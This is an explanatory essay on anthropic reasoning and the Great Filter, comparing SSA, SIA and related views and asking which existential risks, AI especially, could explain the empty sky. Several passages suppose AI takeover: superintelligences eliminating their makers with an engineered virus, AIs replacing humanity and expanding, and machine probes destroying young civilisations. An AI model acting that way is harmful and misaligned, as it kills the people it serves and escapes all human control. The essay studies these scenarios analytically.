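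### A model in which SSA leaves us alone

Grace's three worlds leave out the timing of civilisations and the kinds of star they live around. Tristan Cook included both in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. The model varies eight quantities, including the number of hard steps before intelligent life, how long planets can stay habitable, and the share of civilisations like ours that become grabby. Cook updated on when we arrived, how long Earth has been and will remain habitable, and the absence of visible grabby civilisations.

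The two rules disagreed sharply about whether we are alone in the observable universe. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone was below 0.1% for each of three sets of starting assumptions, leaving aside simulations. Under SSA, it was between 64% and 95%, depending on the assumptions and the reference class.

If we are alone, the steps behind us must have been very hard, and the empty sky is no evidence about the steps ahead. This removes the indirect argument for a late filter. The direct argument depends on the reference class, as Grace said. One of Cook's classes contains only civilisations that have not started to expand, so it gives SSA no direct reason to expect them to fail. His other class includes the colonists. By his formula, when grabby civilisations are rare, SSA with this class favours a small share of successes about as strongly as SIA does. That result is consistent with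 a large filter both behind and ahead of us, so Cook's model doesn't refute Grace's claim about future steps. It does show that SSA and SIA can agree on those steps while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

SSA's result also depends on whether planets around red dwarfs, which can shine for trillions of years, are suitable for advanced life. If they are, most civilisations should arise much later than ours, making us unusually early. SSA therefore gives more weight to hypotheses on which these planets are barren. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years and spread his starting probabilities evenly, the probability that we are alone fell to 59%.

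SIA did favour a smaller share of successful civilisations, as Grace predicted. In the world that made our observations most likely, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours become grabby. That is a much weaker future filter than in her examples, but Cook had ruled out any share below 1% from the start, so the model could not have produced a filter of one in a billion. In the same world, some 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control about 22% of space. We don't see them because their light hasn't reached us. An empty sky therefore allows more successes than Grace's single coloniser suggests.

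### Whether existence is evidence at all

All of this assumes that at least one of the rules is sound. Burock rejects both SSA and SIA, and argues that they misuse a correction statisticians already understand. If the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes, equally often, someone who turns up at a random moment is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap, and so should give long gaps twice the weight. SIA weights worlds by population in the same way.

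Burock objects that this weighting is correct only when the sample is drawn from all the groups together. If one box holds one marble and another holds a hundred, a marble drawn from their combined contents probably came from the fuller box. But if someone tosses a coin to choose a box and then shows you a marble from it, you learn nothing about which box she chose. Burock thinks possible universes are like the second case, because only one of them is real and you were bound to find yourself in it. Your existence therefore cannot be evidence that the universe is a populous one. Applied to Grace's model, this would leave all three worlds equally likely, since each contains a civilisation at our stage.

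The claim that you were bound to find yourself there is the weak point. The marble example guarantees that you will see a marble, but nothing in the early-filter world guarantees that its one civilisation would include you. Burock adds that the actual universe is already settled, but a coin that has landed is settled too, and people can still have evidence about how it fell.

Burock's other main argument is that physical theories contain no first-person facts, so the probability of "I observe this" given such a theory is undefined. He says that if we describe observers in ordinary physical terms, standard methods of inference are enough, without a special anthropic rule. This is a problem for SSA and SIA as Bostrom formulated them, but much less of one for FNC, which leaves out the fact that the observer is you. The existence of somebody with a certain set of memories can be a fact about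 brains, and it is more probable if more planets could have produced such a brain. Someone persuaded by Burock could therefore still reach Neal's result by what Burock would call standard methods.

FNC gives no reason to expect the filter ahead of us if the universe is infinite, as many cosmologists think it may be, because somebody would then have your memories whether the filter is behind us or ahead of us. Neal's interim solution was to ignore the problem of infinity, as he said everyone does in everyday life.

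## What follows for AI and other existential risks

A larger future filter does not make every catastrophe more likely. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (5 November 2010), Grace pointed out that some existential risks cannot be part of the filter. A catastrophe helps to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if it stops a civilisation from colonising space and still allows others, including ours, to exist.

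### Which catastrophes can be filters

Some disasters are too big to be the Great Filter, because if they had stopped earlier civilisations, we wouldn't be here either. For example, if empty space is only temporarily stable, a collapse that began in one place could destroy everything in the observable universe. The same goes for someone switching off our simulation, if we live in one.

Other disasters could destroy humanity, or most of what humans value, without preventing space colonisation. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better than humans at colonising the stars, and so would "uploads", human minds copied onto computers. A civilisation ruled by a repressive state, or one in which human values had slowly eroded, could also colonise other stars.

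Hanson, crediting Grace, made the same point about AI in *Beware Future Filters*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. If other civilisations had built powerful AIs with some pointless goal, such as making paperclips, "we'd see the paperclips out there". For the same reason he ruled out fast-spreading "grey goo", runaway nanomachines that copy themselves. Going through Bostrom's survey of existential risks left him with six candidates: slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, totalitarianism that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens.

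| Catastrophe | Stops visible colonisation from Earth? | Leaves other civilisations able to exist? | Possible filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of empty space, end of a simulation | Yes | No | No |
| AI that replaces humanity and expands | No | Only until it arrives | No |
| Fast grey goo | No | Only until it arrives | No |
| Slow grey goo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war, engineered pandemic, extreme climate change | Yes, if nothing recovers | Yes | Yes |
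| Totalitarian state that ends growth | Yes, if it lasts | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile aliens | Yes | Until they notice | Yes, if they stay hidden |
| AI that replaces humanity and stays at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hostile aliens could be machines. Wilman and colleagues discuss the "deadly probes" hypothesis, in which stealthy, self-copying machines destroy young civilisations throughout a galaxy. An AI of this kind would be a filter for the civilisations it attacked.

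A candidate for the future filter also has to stop nearly every civilisation. Hanson noted that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, lies ahead, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a visible expansion. Natural disasters would stop too few civilisations. Bostrom argued in 2008 that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Wilman and colleagues cite an estimate that a catastrophic supernova or gamma-ray burst strikes Earth about once in a billion years. If a civilisation needs a million years to start expanding, such events would stop only about one civilisation in a thousand.

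Even a disaster that killed every human might only delay expansion into space, in which case it would not be a filter. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, a later post on his blog, Hanson pointed out that Earth should be able to support life for another 1.5 billion years. He doubted that any step in the last half billion years had been especially hard, partly because brains had grown fairly steadily. If most complex animals died, the survivors would still have complex cells and sexual reproduction, and something as advanced as humans would probably evolve again. Hanson came to worry roughly as much about a world government that prevents expansion for as long as life survives, perhaps because it fears that distant colonies would outgrow it.

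The argument from recovery works well for rare accidents, but less well for disasters that technological species nearly always bring on themselves. Suppose only one civilisation in a billion avoids such a disaster, and Earth could produce a new civilisation every 100 million years. The chance that at least one of the next fifteen civilisations would avoid it is only about 15 in a billion, so most of the filter would remain. Nuclear war or engineered pandemics could still be a large filter, but only if almost every species capable of them destroys itself.

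Hanson found this hard to believe. Judging by the sizes of past wars and pandemics, he thought a future one might conceivably kill half of humanity but was much less likely to kill everyone. In 2010 he still thought almost all the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, though he was "not willing to bet our future on that".

### How SIA changes the ranking of risks

SIA raises the probability of future filter steps, but an AI that expands through space isn't a filter step. Grace therefore concluded that AI is less of a concern, relative to other existential risks, than people would otherwise estimate.

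Her model can show how large this effect might be, given an assumption she does not make. The assumption, applied to the version with a thousand planets in each world, is that whenever a civilisation like ours produces colonists, there is an even chance that they are AIs that have replaced their makers.

| Outcome for humanity | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|
| A filter prevents any expansion | 33% | 99.7% |
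| AI replaces humanity and expands | 33% | 0.15% |
| Humanity expands | 33% | 0.15% |

The filter and the AI takeover start out equally likely, but after SIA the filter is more than 600 times as likely. The last two rows remain equal, however. If anything from Earth does reach the stars, it is as likely as before to be an AI that replaced us, so SIA provides no evidence that advanced AI would be safe. Removing the danger from AI would still double humanity's chance of colonising space, though from 0.15% to 0.3% instead of from 33% to 67%. (These figures leave out simulated people, who could undo the shift towards a late filter.)

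Gregory Lewis drew the converse conclusion in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Anyone confident that expanding AI is the main danger to humanity should think that most of the filter is behind us. If many civilisations had reached our stage, we would expect to see some of their AIs, or to have been killed by them already. Suppose that one civilisation in ten at our stage produces an expanding AI. The fact that we see none then suggests that at most a few dozen civilisations have reached our stage. With 10²² star systems, that would put more than 20 of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude in the past.

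Lewis granted that AI could be a serious danger for reasons unrelated to the filter. For example, a planet might have only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and that life might then have a 1 in 10 chance of getting safely through the development of AI.

Grace and Lewis agree that a large future filter and a high risk from expanding AI count against each other. Which belief you should revise depends on how strongly you hold each one, and someone who accepts SIA would need extreme confidence in the AI risk to reject a large future filter. Suppose you give odds of a million to one that one in ten civilisations like ours produces colonists of some kind, rather than one in ten billion. The empty sky is compatible with about ten civilisations at our stage in the first case and ten billion in the second. SIA therefore favours the second by a billion to one, which makes it a thousand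 times as likely as the first overall.

### Whether AI could be the filter after all

Hanson called an AI "unambitious" if its goals give it no reason to spread into space. He suggested that if the filter is the main reason to expect disaster, we should worry much more about unambitious unfriendly AIs than about unfriendly AI in general. He also wondered whether designers should make ambition their first priority, since it seemed much easier to achieve than friendliness.

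For unambitious AI to be a large filter, though, nearly every civilisation would have to build one, and none could build an AI that expanded. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that intelligent machines need not be expansionist, because natural selection would not shape them. In a forum post replying to them, the earth scientist Craig Walton argued that selection would be hard to avoid, because machines that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for resources would evolve much as organisms do. He found it contrived that an AI aggressive enough to eliminate its creators would then never expand into space. He thought it more reasonable that the machines also destroy themselves, or that intelligence is rare and humanity is the first species to get this far.

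The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is the filter because superintelligence arrives before a civilisation can settle other planets securely. He put the typical lifetime of a technological civilisation at 100 to 200 years and used the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations are sending radio signals by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. On optimistic assumptions about life, one such civilisation arises in the Milky Way every century, so only one or two would be transmitting at any time. This fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

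The absence of colonies is much harder to explain than the absence of radio signals. At one civilisation a century, about 100 million would have arisen over the galaxy's ten-billion-year history, and neither they nor the AIs that destroyed them can have visibly filled the galaxy. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel, but he treats their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations early.

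Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that a machine culture's activities should be visible too. Wilman and colleagues accept that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but call the implications for the filter "less clear-cut". They consider it more speculative whether such machines would endanger themselves or machines from other planets.

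Garrett describes one route that meets Grace's conditions. If armies hand decisions to AI and a conflict escalates into nuclear war, the war could destroy both the biological civilisation and its machines. In his other main route, a superintelligence eliminates its makers, for example with an engineered virus, but the superintelligence would survive and could still expand.

In a more recent proposal, AI makes expansion easier instead of preventing it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that few civilisations reach the point where AI can run and extend industry in space with little help. After that point, expansion would require so few resources and be so useful as insurance that at least some civilisations would expand. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light would take roughly the energy that a square kilometre of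 solar collectors gathers in a few hours, and probes at that speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet, however, with small probes and local workshops instead of rebuilt stars. This is a problem for Grace's argument, because if AIs usually spread without changing how their galaxies look, AI takeover could be common and the sky would still appear empty. Ivliev answers that even one such old civilisation in our part of the galaxy should have left traces in or near the Solar System. But if a thorough search found no traces, that would be evidence only about civilisations close enough to reach us, whereas Hanson's estimate of the filter's size draws on all the galaxies we can see.

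### SSA and the number of AI observers

SSA can raise the probability of a catastrophe that isn't part of the filter. Grace noted that it makes an AI catastrophe more probable by the usual Doomsday argument, since a future with fewer people makes our early position less surprising. She added that all of this depends on the reference class.

An example with invented numbers, again not Grace's, shows how much. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far and that two futures are equally likely. In one, another 100 billion people will live. In the other, AI takes over soon and no more humans are born. You know you are among the first 100 billion.

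| Reference class | Our share if humanity survives | Our share if AI takes over | Odds of takeover to survival | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1/2 | 1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Humans and AIs, with 900 billion AIs only after a takeover | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1:5 | 17% |
| Humans and AIs, with 900 billion AIs in both futures | 1/11 | 1/10 | 11:10 | 52% |

If the reference class excludes AIs, SSA favours takeover by two to one. If it includes them and a takeover brings 900 billion of them, SSA favours survival by five to one. Changing the reference class therefore reverses which outcome SSA favours, without any new evidence about how AI will behave. In the third row, AIs become numerous whether or not they take over, and SSA has almost no effect. Under SIA, the probability of takeover stays at 50% in every row, because there are 100 billion people you could be in either future.

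In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Toby Pereira develops the case in the second row. He starts from the fact that other animals vastly outnumber humans, so a random conscious creature would hardly ever be human. To make human experience typical, he weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He then considers AI that surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. If anyone created one such AI, many would probably follow, and together they would account for most of the conscious experience there will ever be. Our experience would then be very untypical, so Pereira concludes that we will probably not create them.

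Weighting by size of mind can greatly increase the effect. If each AI in the second row counts as a thousand humans, the odds against takeover rise from 5:1 to about 4,500:1.

Pereira considers whether AIs might simulate so many people like us that human-level experience would remain common, but he doubts that enough simulations would run. He also discusses John Searle's argument that a digital computer manipulates symbols without understanding them and so could never be conscious. If Searle is right, such machines would fall outside the reference class, and their numbers would not matter. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, yet brains are conscious.

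Pereira's weighting is harder to defend. He introduces it because humans would otherwise be untypical, and it is open to Carlsmith's complaint that supporters of SSA adjust their reference classes to get the answers they want. His conclusion isn't especially comforting either, since it counts against a friendly superintelligence as much as a hostile one, and he allows that we might build neither because we destroy ourselves first.

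### Refuges and fatalism

In his Overcoming Bias post on future filters, Hanson wrote that the Great Filter and the anthropic arguments for a larger future filter were his main reasons for worrying about existential risk. He trusted detailed stories about particular disasters less, because he thought they mostly rested on vague intuitions. His main proposal was to build more and better refuges where some people could survive a global catastrophe. Refuges should help against most of the dangers on his list, such as a virus or a nuclear winter, because these don't target people in hiding. They would do little against hostile aliens, who could dig people out, or against a worldwide totalitarian state, so he also urged people to stop broadcasting to aliens and to try especially hard to avoid such a state.

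In *Future filter fatalism*, Shulman (2012) gave a reason to doubt that precautions of this kind would work. He began with a story used by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as planned. Similarly, if a large filter lies ahead, our adopting a plan to escape it is strong evidence that the plan will fail, because many civilisations before us probably adopted it too.

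Suppose ten billion civilisations have reached our stage, 1% of them built good refuges, and at most one colonised space. A civilisation with refuges then has at most about a one-in-100-million chance of colonising space. Shulman thought a plan could still be promising if we were highly unusual in adopting it, perhaps because some fluke had made it possible. Knowing about the Great Filter would not make us unusual enough, since many other civilisations would have known about it too.

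Shulman's point also weakens the practical case for ranking AI below other risks. If nearly every precaution fails when a large filter lies ahead, precautions do most of their good in the less probable case where the filter is mostly behind us. In that case, seeing no aliens gives us no reason to think a disaster from AI that expands into space is less likely than nuclear war or a pandemic. Someone could accept Grace's probabilities and still devote as large a share of their effort to AI as before.

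Grace restated her conclusion in 2021 in *What is going on in the world?*, a list of more than twenty alternative accounts of what matters most now. According to one, anthropic reasoning and the absence of visible alien civilizations make it very likely that we face a Great Filter, which "appears likely to kill us (and unlikely to be AI)". According to another, AI agents will control the future, and the only thing about our time that will matter in the long run is which agents we create.

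A statistician objected in the comments that we know too little about the past steps to infer much about the future ones from the empty sky. Another reader replied that Grace was also relying on anthropic reasoning, which makes our existence evidence for a late filter. The statistician accepted that the objection did not apply, but remained sceptical of anthropic reasoning from observations that only one person can make, such as how many people have lived before them. That doubt weakens the Doomsday Argument more than Grace's argument from SIA, which relies only on the observation that we have reached a stage that many other civilisations may also have reached.
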